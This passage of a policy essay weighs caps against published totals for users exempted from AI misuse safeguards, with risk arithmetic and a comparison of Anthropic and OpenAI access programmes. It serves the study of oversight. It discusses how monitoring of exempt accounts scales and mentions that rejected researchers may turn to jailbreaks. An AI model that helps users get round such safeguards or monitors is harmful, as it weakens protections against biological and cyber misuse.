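P = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

When each account has a small chance of being misused, the chance that at least one will be is close to the sum of the individual chances. For ten poorly vetted accounts with a 1% chance each, it is 9.6%. For a thousand well-vetted accounts with a 0.005% chance each, it is 4.9%. A cap of 50 accounts would allow the more dangerous group and forbid the safer one.

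Accounts may also become riskier as a programme grows, because developers tend to start with customers they know well, and later applicants may have shorter records and weaker security. If the first 100 accounts each had a 0.1% chance of being misused and the next 900 each had a 0.3% chance, the chance of at least one case of misuse would be 94%. If all 1,000 accounts had a 0.1% chance, it would be 63%.

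Many exempt organisations might store their access keys in the same software, or the developer might rely on one outside company to check identities. A flaw in either could then expose all the accounts that depend on it.

In the extreme case, the only danger is a shared flaw with a 0.1% chance of appearing in a year. The chance of at least one compromised account is then 0.1%, however many accounts there are. But if the flaw appears, it exposes all 1,000 accounts at once, so on average one account a year is compromised, as in the independent case. Looking only at the chance of at least one failure would make the shared flaw seem far safer than it is, because that figure doesn't reflect how many attackers could get in on the same day.

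Close monitoring of exempt accounts can stop a malicious user who has gained access from getting enough help to cause serious harm. If monitors stop nine in ten malicious users in time, the chance that a given account belongs to one they don't stop in time falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. The 5% limit then allows 512 accounts instead of 51.

That gain lasts only if monitoring grows with the programme. If the same team has to cover 1,000 accounts instead of 100, and the share of malicious users it stops falls from 90% to 50%, the yearly chance of at least one undetected case rises from about 1% to 39%. The risk grows roughly fortyfold with a tenfold increase in accounts because each account also gets less attention.

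### Published counts

One published figure concerns Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares its restricted model Mythos Preview. In a notice online by 2 June 2026, Anthropic said it was extending the project to "approximately 150 new organizations in more than fifteen countries", in addition to those already taking part.

*Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan OpenAI published in April 2026, is the company's main public argument for wide access to security models. It describes the kinds of organisation that OpenAI wants to admit to Trusted Access for Cyber, but does not give the number already admitted or a target number.

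The programmes also differ in how much blocking they remove:

| Programme | Number given | Kind of exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 exemptions, safeguards report of May 2025 | None | Full for the real-time classifiers, according to this report; a companion report describes narrower exemptions |
| OpenAI's special access for life scientists, 2025 | None; OpenAI calls the programme "limited" | Partial: help with weapons remains blocked |
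| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, action plan of April 2026 | None | Partial, with tiers that allow more to users who pass stricter checks |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing, notice online by 2 June 2026 | About 150 organisations added | Access to a restricted model; the notice does not describe the remaining blocks |

The Glasswing figure is therefore not a count of full exemptions. Adding it to figures for other programmes would also be misleading, because a security team whose model still refuses to write ransomware poses a different risk from a laboratory whose model has no biology classifier.

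A useful count would include both organisations and people, because an organisation may let one person use its exempt account or several hundred. At the invented rate of 0.1% per organisation, 150 organisations would have a 14% chance of at least one malicious user in a year. If the same rate applied to each person instead, and every organisation gave 20 people access, the chance would be 95%. Neither figure is an estimate for Glasswing.

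### The case against a cap

The number of exempt users is a poor measure of risk, because a careful hospital with partial access counts the same as a careless company with full access. A cap also encourages organisations to route more people through fewer accounts. If OpenAI could exempt only 50 organisations, a large security company might use its place on behalf of hundreds of clients, and OpenAI would know less about who was asking the questions.

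In the action plan, OpenAI argues that a strict limit on the number of users would hold back defenders during the short period in which they have better tools than attackers. It rejects the view that models with strong security skills are so dangerous that only "a very small number of approved partners" should have them. Criminals already use AI to write convincing fraudulent e-mails, develop malware and avoid detection, and they do not need the best models to do so. OpenAI also expects other developers, including makers of open models, to catch up.

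There are many defenders. OpenAI's list includes government agencies, banks, cloud providers, hospitals, school districts and water utilities. Many of the smaller organizations cannot run advanced security models themselves, so OpenAI wants to reach them through intermediaries, such as firms that manage security for others. It calls its approach "controlled acceleration", meaning moving quickly while keeping the ability to monitor users and intervene.

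OpenAI proposes requirements that become stricter as access becomes more powerful, rather than a cap on the number of exempt users. These include identity checks, legal declarations about use, minimum security standards and a duty to report abuse. If risk rises, OpenAI can block more requests, reduce how much each account may use the model, make users verify their identity again, or move them to a lower tier. Unlike a cap, these measures can respond to how people behave.

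OpenAI's defence argument is strongest for finding and repairing flaws in widely used software, and it does not transfer easily to biology exemptions. When a security company finds a flaw and the software's maker releases a repair, millions of people can benefit. Progress in biology is usually slower. A vaccine laboratory's exemption may eventually save many lives, but a vaccine can take years to develop and would not protect people from a different pathogen in the meantime.

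Even in cybersecurity, the plan is a stronger argument for wide access than for unlimited growth in the number of exempt users. OpenAI intends to give priority to organisations whose work protects thousands or millions of other people. If it does, the first organisations admitted will bring the largest benefits, and each later one will tend to add less. The risk from each extra account does not shrink in the same way, and may grow if later applicants are harder to vet. At some point, another full exemption could add more risk than protection, but OpenAI does not estimate in the plan where that point is. Outside evidence on the question is also desirable because OpenAI earns money from access to its models.

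### The case for a cap or a published total

The main advantage of a cap is that an outsider can check it. An auditor who sees a list of 70 exempt institutions and a limit of 50 knows that the developer has broken its rule, but would need far more evidence to decide whether all 70 deserve trust. Because both companies judge their own vetting, a cap would offer some protection against standards gradually falling under commercial pressure.

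A cap also limits the damage from mistakes that the developer has not noticed. If an identity-checking company's checks fail, a programme with 50 members can have at most 50 wrongly exempted accounts. The cap would have to count both accounts and the people who use them, or organisations could avoid it by sharing accounts.

The case for capping the number of exempt users is strongest for full exemptions in biology, where the worst outcome is extremely severe and probably only a modest number of laboratories unavoidably need an exemption. It is weakest for partial exemptions in cybersecurity, where many thousands of people defend networks for a living. A single cap across both fields would be too loose for biology or too tight for cybersecurity.

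Setting the cap as a share of all users would not help. OpenAI puts its weekly users at more than 900 million, so a limit of 0.01% would allow over 90,000 exemptions. One developer's cap also would not limit the total across the industry. OpenAI warns in its plan that malicious actors already spread their activity over several models, accounts and platforms. A front company that Anthropic turned away could apply to OpenAI, or to both under different names. OpenAI also calls in the plan for developers to share information about abuse faster, which would address this problem better than separate caps.

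A cap also harms honest researchers. A virologist who applies once all the places are taken needs an exemption as much as earlier applicants did, and now has a reason to look for a jailbreak instead. A developer could reduce this problem by ending exemptions that users no longer need, which would free places and close accounts that get little monitoring.

Publishing the total number of exempt users would avoid most of the drawbacks of capping it. It would exclude no one and would let outsiders see whether a programme had grown larger than the evidence for its safety supports. To be useful, the figures would have to separate full from partial exemptions, biology from cybersecurity, and organisations from individual users. The developer could publish them without naming anyone. A competitor might learn something about the developer's business, but that is a weak reason for secrecy when the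 developer has already announced how many organisations it is adding, as Anthropic did for Glasswing.

Anthropic's policy does not require its Risk Reports to state the number of exempt users, so the company can leave the figure out without redacting anything. If a report did include the figure, Anthropic could not remove it from the public version without disclosing the redaction. The company also aims to give a brief reason for each redaction.

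A total alone would not stop a developer from expanding too quickly. Adding reviews at fixed sizes, such as 50, 100 and 200 full exemptions, would do more. To keep expanding the programme, the developer would have to show at each review that its vetting still rejects false applicants and that its monitors still find misuse as quickly as before. This would not require anyone to know the right final number in advance, as a permanent cap would. It would also make growth a reason for review, which the present rules do not.
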